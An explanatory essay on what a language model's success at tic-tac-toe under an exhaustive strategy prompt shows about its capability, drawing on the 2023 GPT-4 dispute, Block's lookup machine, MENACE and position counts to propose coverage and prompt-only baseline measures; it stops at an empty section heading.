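# When a language model plays a small game only from an exhaustive prompt: what the result shows and how to report it

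## A tic-tac-toe prompt for GPT-4 and the dispute over it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a well-known example that most people used through the chat service ChatGPT. The text a user gives the model is called the prompt, and it can be anything from a short question to many pages of instructions. The same model often does far better at a task with one prompt than with another. Researchers use the term elicitation for work on prompts, tools or extra training to get a model to show what it can do.

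Test results are harder to interpret when they depend on how the model is prompted. A model may lose at a simple game when a user only asks it to play, but play correctly when the prompt spells out the whole strategy. An exhaustive prompt states what to do in every position, or nearly every position, that can arise in a game. People disagree about what a good result with such a prompt shows about the model, and the best-known dispute concerns GPT-4 and tic-tac-toe.

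### The game and two ways to write down a strategy

Tic-tac-toe, or noughts and crosses, is a game for two players on a three-by-three grid. The players take turns marking squares, one with X and the other with O, and by convention X starts. The first to get three marks in a row, column or diagonal wins. If the grid fills up with no such line, the game is a draw. Perfect play by both sides always leads to a draw, so no player can beat a perfect opponent.

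A player can still lose quickly. Suppose X opens in the top left corner and O answers in the square to the right of it. X takes the centre, which threatens the diagonal, and O has to block in the bottom right corner. X then creates a fork by taking the bottom left corner, which threatens two lines at once. O can block only one of them. O's mistake was the first reply, because the centre is the only reply to a corner opening that avoids a forced loss.

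A position is the arrangement of the board at one moment, together with the player whose turn it is. A policy is a complete rule that names a move for every position a player can face. One way to write a policy down is as a lookup table, a list of positions with a move beside each: "X in the top left corner, all else empty, O to move: take the centre." The webcomic xkcd once fitted a table of this kind into a single drawing. explain xkcd's *832*, a fan-written commentary, describes two large square maps, one for each player, with smaller boards nested inside the squares up to five levels deep. A reader who follows the map never has to think about tic-tac-toe at all. (The commentary also lists slips in the drawing, among them a panel with a missing X, so even a complete table needs checking.)

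The other way is to give a procedure. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used one in a 1972 tic-tac-toe program that amounts to eight rules in order of priority. The player completes a line if possible, otherwise blocks the opponent's line, otherwise makes a fork, and otherwise prevents one. After that, the player takes the centre, then the corner opposite the opponent's, then any corner, then any side. This policy is as complete as the table and fits in a short paragraph, but the player still has to recognise when two marks stand in a line or a fork is coming.

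Language models of that period needed help with the game. In AI Weirdness' *optimum tic tac toe*, ChatGPT lost every game. It once drew a board on which X could win immediately by completing the middle row, then wrote that X could not win and should block. Somani (2024) beat OpenAI's later GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus in every game, although both could explain the rules and the aim. Somani suspected that the models might be misreading the board, and made 100 random boards to test whether a model could tell a won game from a drawn or unfinished one. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI's o1 also lost, and that it kept losing to the same line of play in a chat that already contained its earlier defeats. All of these models are old now, and current ones may play differently, but these losses explain why a conversation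 in which GPT-4 played well attracted notice.

### The "logic core" posts of May 2023

On 27 May 2023, the Twitter user kenshin9000_ posted screenshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 choosing chess moves very late in the game, in one case at move 149. At the time, chat models tended to lose track of a chess game and make illegal moves long before that. kenshin9000_ claimed that the models have a "logic core" that becomes active when a user presents information in certain exact representations. According to kenshin9000_, the order and format matter, probably because some formats are much more common than others in the training data.

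The evidence was informal. In one chat, kenshin9000_ had GPT-3.5 generate its answer 17 times and got a legal, decent move each time. Other chats contained invented pieces or illegal moves, but pointing out the error and repeating the original board description usually corrected them in fewer than three tries. kenshin9000_ also reported occasional draws against Stockfish 8, a strong chess program, running on one processor core with half a second of thinking time. For those games, a separate program that GPT-4 had written turned the board into a more detailed description in plain language.

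Somebody in the thread asked where the list of legal moves came from. kenshin9000_ answered that the prompts supplied it and that the model then reasoned about which move was best. This makes the 17 legal moves in a row much less impressive, since anyone who picks at random from such a list will also play legally. The quality of the moves still has to be explained. kenshin9000_ argued, with some merit, that there are vastly more possible chess games than recorded ones, so a model that finds good moves at move 149 can hardly be remembering them.

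Several people had asked whether GPT-4 could be brought to play tic-tac-toe optimally. In reply, kenshin9000_ linked to one shared conversation, called it a first example, and warned that the method was not stable yet. kenshin9000_ planned to share the full method once it no longer failed or led GPT-4 to make false statements about the board, and wrote that the same theory of representations applied to tic-tac-toe as to chess.

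The theory may carry over from chess to tic-tac-toe even though the argument for it does not. Good moves in an unfamiliar chess position suggest some kind of reasoning because no prompt can list the answers for chess. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for a person to write down every answer in advance, so with a long enough prompt, GPT-4 could play correctly in a position not seen in training by copying the answer from the prompt.

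Another participant suggested a harder test, a game with slightly different pieces on a board of a different size, and expected the models to play it rather badly. kenshin9000_ replied that the models could handle new rules, piece names and board sizes, and promised examples.

### ReaderM and the unnamed critic

A commenter named ReaderM linked to the conversation at least three times on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and reasoning. ReaderM used the first two links to show that optimal play has to be explained in "excruciating detail". With the third, ReaderM stated without qualification that GPT-4 can play tic-tac-toe.

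That statement comes from an argument in early 2024, no earlier than February, since ReaderM cites a chess paper from that month in it. The critic's side is known only from lines that ReaderM quoted before answering them, which don't identify the critic or the thread. The critic objected that GPT-4 had needed 4,000 words, or about 8,000 tokens, for a "9-state 9-turn game", with "the entire strategy written out by a ...". (Tic-tac-toe has nine squares but hundreds of positions.) ReaderM did not dispute any of this and replied, "Ok? That's how you teach anybody anything."

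That reply has some merit. People do learn tic-tac-toe by being told to take the centre, and we still say that a child who follows this advice is playing the game. But a teacher normally checks whether a lesson has worked by taking the notes away or setting a problem the lesson did not cover. GPT-4 had its notes in the prompt. If those notes also covered every position in the game, the conversation cannot show whether GPT-4 had learned anything in the way a pupil does.

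The critic then invited ReaderM to extrapolate to chess, go "or any serious game". The point was presumably that if a tiny game takes thousands of words of strategy, a large one would take more than anybody could write. ReaderM replied with examples of models that already played large games. One was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that played chess at roughly 1800 Elo, the rating of a good club player, and almost never made an illegal move. ReaderM also pointed to a chess network of grandmaster strength and to work on poker.

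These are counterexamples to the idea that language models and their relatives cannot play serious games. They have little bearing on the tic-tac-toe prompt, though, because the chess skill came from training. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played respectable chess when users gave it little more than a record of the moves so far, without a written strategy. If anything, the comparison makes it stranger that another OpenAI model apparently needed a 4,000-word prompt to play tic-tac-toe.

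The critic then wrote that the "actual point" was that transformers (the type of neural network behind these models) cannot teach themselves to play a game. ReaderM called this a gut claim and asked for a proof. The critic gave Sudoku as an example of real learning, where somebody hands you a book of puzzles and tells you to have fun, and you work it out. ReaderM described this in prompting terms as "few shot + scratchpad", meaning a few examples in the prompt and room to write down intermediate steps.

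As the argument went on, the critic narrowed the claim to say that a transformer alone could not learn, by trial and error, a game as hard as chess that was absent from its training data. The critic allowed that a larger system with a transformer at its core might well do it. ReaderM thought this distinction was empty because the additions were trivial to build. As an example, ReaderM mentioned Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model explores several partial solutions and drops the bad ones, and said it had already raised scores on Sudoku and on an arithmetic puzzle called the Game of 24.

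By then the dispute was no longer about the tic-tac-toe conversation. ReaderM had defended the claim "GPT-4 can play this game", and the critic had attacked the claim "a transformer can learn a game by itself". Both could be right. If a model follows a complete set of instructions without error, that satisfies the first claim on a generous reading of "play", but it isn't evidence for or against the second.

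### The missing text

No copy of its text has turned up, so it is unknown whether the prompt was a table, a procedure or a mixture of the two. ReaderM's "excruciating detail" and the critic's "entire strategy" could describe any of the three.

The critic's figures are a weak clue to what the prompt contained. A token is the unit in which a model processes text, and it can be a word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of three-quarters of an English word per token, so 4,000 words of ordinary prose would be about 5,300 tokens. The critic's number was 8,000. Coordinates, brackets and board diagrams use more tokens per word than prose does, so a careful count of 8,000 would suggest a text full of board notation. But the critic may have just doubled the number of words.

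It is unclear whether a human wrote all 4,000 of them. *32K of Context in Your Pocket* (Pike, 2023) reported at the time that the version of GPT-4 most users could expect at launch had a limit of 8,000 tokens. Such a limit has to cover the model's answers as well as the prompt, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens would have left almost no room for a game. The critic was probably counting the whole conversation, including GPT-4's side, in which case the instructions were shorter than the dispute suggests.

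Even so, they were probably much longer than a player who can read the board would need. Newell and Simon's eight rules take up perhaps a hundred words. If kenshin9000_ needed many times that, the short version may not have worked, and the extra text may have explained how to find the lines and threats that a human sees at a glance. Or it may have listed positions one after another. GPT-4 would have had some work to do on every move if it was following instructions, but with a list it would only have had to find the right entry.

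### Two readings, and what would decide between them

Both sides accept that GPT-4 made good moves in that conversation with that prompt. ReaderM counts this as being able to play. In this view, GPT-4 had failed before because nobody had explained the game properly, and the prompt served as a lesson. Following long instructions through a whole game is also something of an achievement, because the player has to keep track of the board and find the instruction that applies. ChatGPT had been failing to keep track of boards it had drawn itself.

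The critic argues that the person who wrote the prompt had already chosen the moves, and GPT-4 only had to find them. On this view, GPT-4 deserves credit for reading the prompt and finding the matching move, which a very simple program could also do if the prompt were a table. Saying that GPT-4 can play tic-tac-toe would therefore credit it with the prompt writer's knowledge of the game.

A tester who wants to choose between these readings must first settle which claim is at stake, because ReaderM and the critic never did. The 2023 case leaves nearly all the remaining questions open. The critic said that the prompt contained the whole strategy, but nobody published a count of the positions whose moves were written in it. Neither the Twitter thread nor the LessWrong exchange reports how GPT-4 would have done in the same games with only the rules, or with half of the text. It is also unclear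 whether GPT-4 would have found the right move in a position that the prompt left out, or under a changed rule. kenshin9000_ promised examples of changed rules for chess. When GPT-4 went wrong, it may have misread the instructions or chosen badly where they gave no answer. There is also no record of how many prompts and conversations kenshin9000_ discarded before posting this one, only a remark that the method was not yet stable, which implies that some of the other games went worse.

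## Decide what the result is meant to show

"GPT-4 can play tic-tac-toe" can mean at least five things. A tester should pick one and write it down before running any games, because the same games can be good evidence for one claim and almost no evidence for another. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate it with an imaginary man, Kevin, who says he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If examiners test him only on vases from the Yuan dynasty, his score is evidence of his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike.

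### Five things that "it can play" may mean

The most modest claim is that the model can execute written instructions, meaning that it can carry them out correctly without having to work out what to do. An exhaustive prompt tests this well because the tester knows the instruction for each position and can count the errors. But the 2023 case covers very few positions, since it is one conversation and a player makes at most five moves in a game of tic-tac-toe. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items. In tic-tac-toe, these groups might be openings, forced blocks and forks. The paper treats a single failed item as an observation that does not yet amount to a diagnosis, and the same caution should apply to a single good game.

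Most people who hear that GPT-4 can play the game will probably assume the stronger claim that it can choose good moves once it knows the rules. Testing this claim requires a bare-rules prompt, which gives only the rules, the current position and the answer format. Success with an exhaustive prompt doesn't support the claim, because the prompt's writer has already chosen the moves. It may even be slight evidence against the claim, because somebody who writes thousands of words of strategy has probably tried a shorter prompt first and seen it fail. However, a short prompt can also fail because of its wording.

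ReaderM's comparison with teaching needs a different claim, that the model can learn the game from a lesson and then play correctly in positions, or under rules, that the lesson did not cover. The tester has to show that the model gets those cases right with the lesson and wrong without it, since otherwise it may already have known the answers. Success with an exhaustive prompt can't support this claim, because the prompt already covers every position.

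Someone building a tic-tac-toe app may only care whether the model and the prompt together play well. Tests with an exhaustive prompt can fully support the claim that they do, if the results hold over enough games. Because this claim is about the pair, a report has to identify the prompt as precisely as the model, and a new version of either needs a new test.

The last claim is that a user who has the prompt could get the same result. Harding and Sharadin distinguish claims about models from claims about what people can do with them. They point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to use a model to create malware even if the model cannot create it alone. To support the claim about users, a tester would give the prompt to several people, have each start a fresh conversation, and count how many succeed. One conversation posted by the prompt's author is weak evidence, especially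 when the author warns that the method is not yet stable. The tester should also consider what those people could have done with the prompt alone. Anyone with a complete written strategy for tic-tac-toe can play from it with a pencil, so GPT-4 adds almost nothing to what they can do.

### Block's lookup machine

The critic's complaint that the moves come from the prompt rather than the model resembles an older argument in philosophy. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass without thinking.

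In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are sensible. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers. A smaller version is a tree in which the programmers write just one reply to each thing the judge might type. The xkcd drawing is a tree of this kind for tic-tac-toe.

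Although people design every machine, Block argues that one with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, however much its designers had helped, just as our intelligence is ours even if our parents worked hard to produce it. The lookup machine is different because, when it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun for that point in that conversation.

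When GPT-4 makes a good move, the tester can check whether the writer of the prompt had already picked it for that position. If the prompt lists the position with "take the centre" beside it, the writer had. If the writer only told the player to make a fork whenever possible, GPT-4 had to find the square itself and deserves much more credit for the move.

Block also imagines a man called Jones who looks like a genius because he plays two chess grandmasters at once, but he is copying each one's moves against the other. For Block, a performance is misleading as a sign of intelligence to the degree that it echoes somebody else's. Jones gets his moves from people who are looking at the game, whereas the lookup machine's programmers finished their work before the conversation began. This difference can also matter when someone tests a language model. In the chess chats, kenshin9000_ pointed out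 mistakes as they happened. If a user does that during a game of tic-tac-toe, the later moves depend partly on someone watching the board, and the result no longer comes from the model and the prompt alone.

Block's machine only matches strings of characters, whereas GPT-4 with an exhaustive prompt has to recognise the current position in a text that may describe it in different words. A person who plays from the xkcd map is obviously intelligent, but the game shows only that the person can read a map. Similarly, Block's argument gives us a reason not to infer from the 2023 conversation that GPT-4 can choose moves, but no reason to conclude that it can't.

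### The reply from size, and why it fails here

The usual objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it, which he had considered himself. He roughly estimated that it would have to store about 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. This did not worry him, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. He also thought the list could be shortened, for instance by limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words.

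According to *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay about giant lookup tables, a table of all Basic English conversations with twenty remarks of ten words each would need 7.6 × 10^585 entries. Block's tree would still need about 10^293 branches, even though it stores only one reply to each remark, because the judge's ten remarks can vary.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that a machine that converses by looking up its answers is logically possible, but thinks a practical test doesn't need to rule out every logical possibility. Shieber (2006) proposed accepting statistical rather than logical proof, with weak assumptions about what could physically exist. Under those assumptions, a long, sensible conversation is very strong evidence that the machine being tested is not looking up its answers.

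How long is long enough? In the calculations for *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), people speak 200 words a minute and each word carries 5 bits of information. Each second of conversation therefore adds about 16.7 bits, which multiplies the number of possible conversations by roughly 100,000. If a store can hold N bits, the longest conversation it can cover is about

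$$t = \frac{\log_2 N}{16.7} \text{ seconds.}$$

Shieber first considers a store as large as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, a unit vastly smaller than an atom. It would run out after about 37 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times older, and the store correspondingly larger, the limit would rise by only 0.6 seconds. Allowing for the time a signal needs to cross the store lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds. These assumptions are generous, so a machine that talks sensibly for several minutes must be doing something other than lookup.

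A similar argument rules out lookup from a prompt in chess, but not in tic-tac-toe, whose whole table fits in a single drawing. Even a perfect record over any number of tic-tac-toe games is compatible with pure lookup, because later games go through the same small set of positions as earlier ones.

The tester can read the prompt and count the positions for which it gives the move, whereas Turing's judge can only guess from outside whether there is a lookup table. GPT-4 may also have learned tic-tac-toe strategy in training, but if it could use that knowledge reliably, it presumably would not have needed the prompt.

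### Succeeding when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin think that most people who test models use a simple idea of capability. In this view, a model can do a task if some prompt, together with other settings, gets it to do the task reliably. ReaderM would then be right about GPT-4 if kenshin9000_'s prompt worked reliably.

They find this too generous because a model can give correct answers by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but this doesn't show that it can add.

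Under their own proposal, the conditional analysis of model abilities, a model is able to do a task if there are some background conditions, including the prompt, in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They say a model is trying when aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that the model wants anything. To find out whether a model is trying, a tester checks that its answer changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same otherwise. In the example, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but the model still outputs 57. It was repeating a number, so its answer does not count as an attempt at addition.

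Harding and Sharadin want to rule out prompts that let a model succeed by repeating back what the user has told it. An exhaustive prompt seems to be one of these, but the simple version of their test would not catch a complete and correct table. A model that copies from such a table changes its move when the position changes and keeps the same move when the user merely rewords the question, just as a good player would. The tester has to alter the prompt itself, for example by replacing a good move in it with a losing one. Harding and Sharadin suggest the same check for addition, where the tester changes the 57 in the instruction and sees whether the answer changes too. If the model plays the losing move, its behaviour is better explained by following the text than by choosing moves. This is not conclusive, because a model that could play well might still obey a bad instruction.

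A footnote in their paper partly supports ReaderM. They write that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would seem fair to say that he can detect forgeries. Tic-tac-toe, unlike conversation, is small enough to memorise completely. So a model that had memorised the whole table in training could reasonably count as able to play, even if it only looked up moves.

The table in an exhaustive prompt, however, is outside the trained network. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with that network and treat everything around it, including the prompt, as background. Kevin's memories are part of him, unlike a catalogue that somebody hands him at the door. With the catalogue, he may do good work for an auction house that always provides one. Harding and Sharadin would call this a specific ability, one that holds in a particular setting, as opposed to a generic ability. GPT-4 could have a specific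 ability in an app that always includes the prompt, which means that the model and the prompt together play well.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system knows, its competence, from what it does, its performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this distinction to machines and focuses mostly on failures that hide knowledge. Babies seem to know something about gravity, since they stare longer, as if surprised, when psychologists show them a puppet show in which an object floats without support. They still drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but this may only reflect poor control of their hands.

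A defender of GPT-4 could make the same argument about tic-tac-toe. Perhaps GPT-4 could already play but had trouble reading the board, and the prompt removed that obstacle. Somani had a similar suspicion about later models. The argument is good if the prompt contains only format help, which is text that makes the task easier to read or answer but gives no information about which move is good, such as numbers for the squares. An exhaustive prompt, however, is full of content help, which is text that does give that information. The babies did not learn from the puppet show that unsupported objects fall. If they had, their surprise would have been much weaker evidence that they already knew.

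Firestone also describes a case where removing an obstacle made little difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuited to it. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. The equivalent test for GPT-4 would give it every kind of format help and no content help. If it still lost, misreading the board would be a much less likely explanation.

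The opposite error is to infer competence from a good performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give the example of a student who does well in an exam by cheating, without knowing the subject. The user gave GPT-4 the prompt openly, so a closer comparison is an open-book exam in which the book contains the answer key and a good mark shows that the student can find the right answer in it.

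### Does the prompt teach?

ReaderM's comparison with teaching holds only if the lesson transfers to cases it did not cover. Suppose a teacher shows a child how to block two Xs in the top row. A child who later blocks two Xs on a diagonal has understood what blocking is for, whereas one who can block only the top row has memorised an answer.

When a person does one sophisticated thing, we often assume without checking that they can do many related things. *Performance and Competence*, a blog post, reports an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that this assumption is reasonable for people but not for machines. The models that Somani beat could explain the rules of tic-tac-toe and still lost every game, which would be surprising in an adult. We can give a child who plays well after a lesson some credit for wider ability because of what we know about children in general, but a language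 model needs to be tested on new cases.

A fair test of what the model learned from the prompt keeps the prompt in place and sets problems it doesn't cover. Removing the prompt would not be a fair test, because a prompt does not change the trained network, and a fresh conversation without it normally starts from where the model was before. An exhaustive prompt covers every position in the ordinary game, so the tester must either cut some positions from the prompt or change the rules.

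In other comments, ReaderM gave a better example of learning. A language model trained only on protein sequences came to represent biological structure and function. ReaderM concluded that models are not limited to what the people who supply their data have figured out. That may well be right, but the tic-tac-toe prompt cannot support it, because the prompt gives the correct move for every position and the model can at best match the person who wrote it.

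Still, there is a reasonable case for giving GPT-4 some credit, because people get instructions too, and testers have sometimes denied them to models. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experiment in which people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better. Refusing on principle to count success after a long prompt would rule out this result too. But Lampinen's prompt did not contain the answers to the test, and the models did this well even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

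It would also be unfair to demand that GPT-4 find its moves the way a thoughtful human would. Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a method merely because it differs from ours, and argue that we should judge it by whether it is robust and general. Many adults who never lose at tic-tac-toe probably rely on a few rules somebody once told them, and we don't usually say that they can't play. If kenshin9000_'s prompt was a procedure like Newell and Simon's, GPT-4 would deserve much the same credit as those adults. If it was a list of positions, GPT-4 should get credit for careful reading, which is still worth something in a model that had trouble with the game before.

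## Count how much of the game the prompt contains

Tic-tac-toe is small enough that a tester can measure how much of the game a prompt contains before running the model. The text of the 2023 prompt is missing, so we can only work out what would have fit in it.

### How large the game is

Lomont (2024), in *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, used a program to play through all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. The first player wins 131,184, the second wins 77,904, and 46,080 are draws. Different games often reach the same position by a different order of moves, so there are only 5,478 distinct positions, including the empty board and all the finished ones. Rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing that matters to the player, and if we count all such variants as one, 765 positions remain.

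A second count gives the same result. A comment under Gustafson's *Visualizing the game graphs of Tic-Tac-Toe-like games* lists the number of positions after zero to nine marks, treating rotations and reflections as the same position: 1, 3, 12, 38, 108, 174, 204, 153, 57 and 15. These add up to 765. The game is over in 138 of them, according to *Number of distinct terminal tic-tac-toe positions after n plays*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Another 34 have a single empty square, so the move is forced. That leaves 593 positions with a choice of moves, 304 for the first player and 289 for the second.

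### A table made of matchboxes

In 1961 the British computer scientist Donald Michie built MENACE (the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine), a tic-tac-toe machine made of matchboxes and coloured beads. It always moved first. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) explains how it worked. Each box stood for one position, with a drawing of the board on its face, and each colour of bead stood for a square. To get a move, the operator found the box for the current position, shook it and tilted it forward. The first bead to reach a V-shaped partition at the front determined the move.

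The machine improved because Michie changed the beads after each game. If it lost, he removed the bead it had used from each box opened in that game. If it drew, he added one bead of the same colour to each of those boxes, and if it won, he added three. Scroggs reports in *MENACE* that the first tournament lasted 220 games and 16 hours, and that the machine drew consistently after the first 20 games.

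Michie's paper gives the number of boxes as 287, but later accounts, including Chalkdust's *Menace*, give 304. The position counts support the later figure. The first player has a real choice after zero, two, four and six marks. Of the 204 positions with six marks, 21 are already finished, which leaves 183, so the total is 1 + 12 + 108 + 183 = 304. It is unclear how Michie arrived at 287.

MENACE is a lookup table that learned, so a player that looks up its moves may still have learned them. With an exhaustive prompt, however, the person who wrote it has already filled the boxes, and the model does the job of MENACE's operator, who finds the right box and reads off the bead. That job takes some care. The Chalkdust article reports that a single game on a homemade copy of MENACE took surprisingly long, partly because of the search for the right box.

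### What fits into 8,000 tokens

A player with a fixed policy never meets most of the positions in the game. Someone who always opens in the centre, for example, never has to continue from a corner opening. The prompt therefore needs a much smaller table.

Suppose the prompt is for the first player. It has to name one opening move. The opponent then has eight possible replies, and the prompt must name a move for each. After each of those moves the opponent has six replies, which makes 48 cases, and after each of the next moves four replies, which makes 192. The first player's fifth move is forced because only one square is left. The number of real choices is therefore at most

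$$1 + 8 + 48 + 192 = 249.$$

The critic in the 2023 dispute put the prompt at about 8,000 tokens, which allows 32 tokens per choice. An entry such as "X centre, O top left, X bottom right, O top right: take top middle" needs roughly 20, so a complete table would fit even though each entry repeats the whole game so far. A nested list like the xkcd map would be shorter because it gives the shared opening moves only once. The shorter format matters if the critic's figure also counted GPT-4's answers, since the prompt itself would then have been under that figure.

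The moves themselves take up almost none of this space. To pick out one of *n* empty squares takes log₂ *n* bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. If writer and reader agree beforehand on the order of the 249 cases, the writer only has to send the chosen squares, which takes at most

$$\log_2 9 + 8\log_2 7 + 48\log_2 5 + 192\log_2 3 \approx 441 \text{ bits},$$

or about 55 bytes. That is less than a line of text. Nearly everything else in a 4,000-word table would serve to describe the positions and help the reader find the right one.

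In principle, a player doesn't need even these 441 bits. The rules of tic-tac-toe determine which moves are good, and anyone who can search through the possible games can work them out. The table only saves the player that work, so it helps less the more of the work the player could have done alone.

The same count is larger for the second player, because the opponent moves first and has nine squares to choose from. The second player faces at most 9 + 63 + 315 + 945 = 1,332 choices. A plain list of whole games would not fit in 8,000 tokens, which would allow only six tokens per choice.

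Both figures are upper bounds because they count histories (the sequences of moves that lead to a choice) rather than distinct positions. If the opponent takes the same two squares in a different order and the policy gives the same replies, the table needs only one entry for the resulting position. Many games also end early. Lomont used a solver, a program that can prove no smaller solution exists, to find the smallest table that still plays perfectly. It needs 22 entries for a player who opens in the centre, 74 for the second player and 96 for both roles together.

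| Table | Entries | Tokens per entry, out of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First player, fixed policy, every history | 249 at most | 32 |
| Second player, fixed policy, every history | 1,332 at most | 6 |
| MENACE, first player, any policy | 304 | 26 |
| Lomont, first player | 22 | 364 |
| Lomont, second player | 74 | 108 |
| Lomont, both roles | 96 | 83 |

Lomont's tables and MENACE's boxes treat rotated and mirrored boards as the same. A reader who uses them has to rotate or mirror the board mentally and then convert the move back, which may have been hard for a model that misread boards. The prompt could instead list each entry in all its orientations, of which there are at most eight. The 96 entries would then become at most 768, leaving about ten tokens for each. That is probably just enough in a compact notation.

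So a prompt of the reported length could have contained the answer to every position GPT-4 might face, at least when it moved first and probably in both roles, but the actual prompt may not have.

### Coverage and the prompt-only baseline

When the text is available, the tester can measure its coverage, the share of the positions tested whose correct move can be read off the prompt without reasoning about the game. If *T* is the set of positions in the test,

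$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of positions in } T \text{ for which the prompt states a correct move}}{\text{number of positions in } T}.$$

Before counting, the tester has to decide which moves are correct. One standard accepts any move that avoids a forced loss. A stricter one also requires the player to keep any forced win. The minimax algorithm can supply the answer key for either standard. It searches every continuation, assuming the opponent plays as well as possible, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Liga and Pasetto compare language models with minimax in *Testing the reasoning of Large Language Models on tic-tac-toe*. Many positions have several correct moves, so the key should list all of them.

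Coverage also depends on how the tester chooses *T*. A prompt that only advises opening in the centre covers one of the first player's 249 choices, or 0.4 per cent. But the first player makes at most four real choices in a game, and the opening is always one of them, so the same advice covers at least a quarter of the first player's choices in play. A report should state whether it counts each position once or as often as it occurs.

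The prompt-only baseline is the score of a simple program that matches each position to the prompt's text and copies the move given there. It expresses coverage as a score that the tester can compare with the model's. To build the program, the tester goes through the prompt and enters every statement of the form "in this position, play there" in a table, including any that are mistaken. The program converts each test position into the table's notation and plays the move in the matching entry, or a random legal move if there is no match. It faces the same positions and opponents as the model. The tester should finish the table before seeing the model's answers, because a tester who knows that the model got a move right may be tempted to read a vague sentence as an instruction to play it.

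The expected score on single positions is easy to work out. Let *C* be the coverage, *W* the share of positions for which the prompt states a wrong move, and *r* the chance that a random legal move is correct in the remaining positions. Then

$$\text{baseline} = C + (1 - C - W)\,r.$$

Suppose a prompt correctly covers 90 per cent of the positions, and half of the legal moves are good in each of the rest. Following the prompt where it applies and moving at random elsewhere gives a baseline of 95 per cent. A model that also scores 95 per cent may be following the prompt accurately, but its score is no evidence that it can choose a good move without it. To find out, the tester would have to score the other 10 per cent of positions separately.

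Random play can also earn draws in whole games. Lomont ran long series of games between perfect players and a player that moved at random. When the random player went first, it drew between 15 and 22 per cent of its games, depending on the perfect policy it faced. When it went second, it drew 3 or 4 per cent. One draw by a model that moved first is therefore weak evidence that it played better than random, even if its opponent made no mistakes.

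The tester also has to decide how much the matching program may do. If it compares boards only as written, it will miss an entry for the same board rotated. A second version that tries all eight orientations is still a lookup program, and the difference between the two scores shows how much of the table depends on recognizing rotated or reflected boards. But if the program can find lines and forks by itself, it uses knowledge of the game that its programmer supplied, and its score no longer measures what the prompt supplies.

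Some prompts give advice without naming any moves. Liga and Pasetto numbered the squares, listed all the winning lines, and asked the model to block the user whenever the user was close to winning. The numbers are format help and the list restates the rules, but the request to block is content help. A program that looked up positions in this prompt would find no moves to copy, so the coverage is zero. Low coverage rules out copied answers but not useful hints, so the tester should record any hints as well.

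### A complete strategy with almost no coverage

A set of rules can be complete and still have very low coverage. Newell and Simon's eight rules are a complete policy, but a player can read very few of the moves off them without thinking about the game.

To apply the first rule, the player has to check eight lines for one that holds two of their own marks and an empty square. For the second rule, the player makes the same check for the opponent's marks. For the third, the player has to imagine a mark in each empty square and see whether it would create two threats at once.

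The fourth rule, against the opponent's forks, is harder. Suppose X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn. X threatens to fork by taking either of the other corners. Taking one of them, the obvious reply, loses for O because X blocks O's diagonal threat in the last free corner, and that block is itself a fork. O has to take a side square instead, which forces X to block on the opposite side, where X gets no fork. The full rule covers this by allowing O to make two in a row only if the forced reply doesn't give X a fork, so the player has to look several moves ahead, whereas a table would just have "take a side" next to a drawing of the board.

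The last four rules (centre, opposite corner, any corner, any side) are easy to follow, but they apply only when the first four don't. A player can skip the first four without checking anything only while each side has at most one mark, because a line or a fork needs more marks than that. This is true of 1 + 3 + 12 = 16 of the 593 positions with a real choice, so even counted generously, the coverage is below 3 per cent.

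The tester's standard of correctness also matters here. Suppose X has a corner, O has the opposite corner, and X is to move. X can force a win by taking a third corner, but the rules send X to the centre, after which good defence gives O a draw. This position never arises for a player who follows the rules from the start, because that player opens in the centre. But a tester who sets up positions at random will come across it, and under the stricter standard would have to mark a model wrong for following the rules.

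### The chess prompt of 2023

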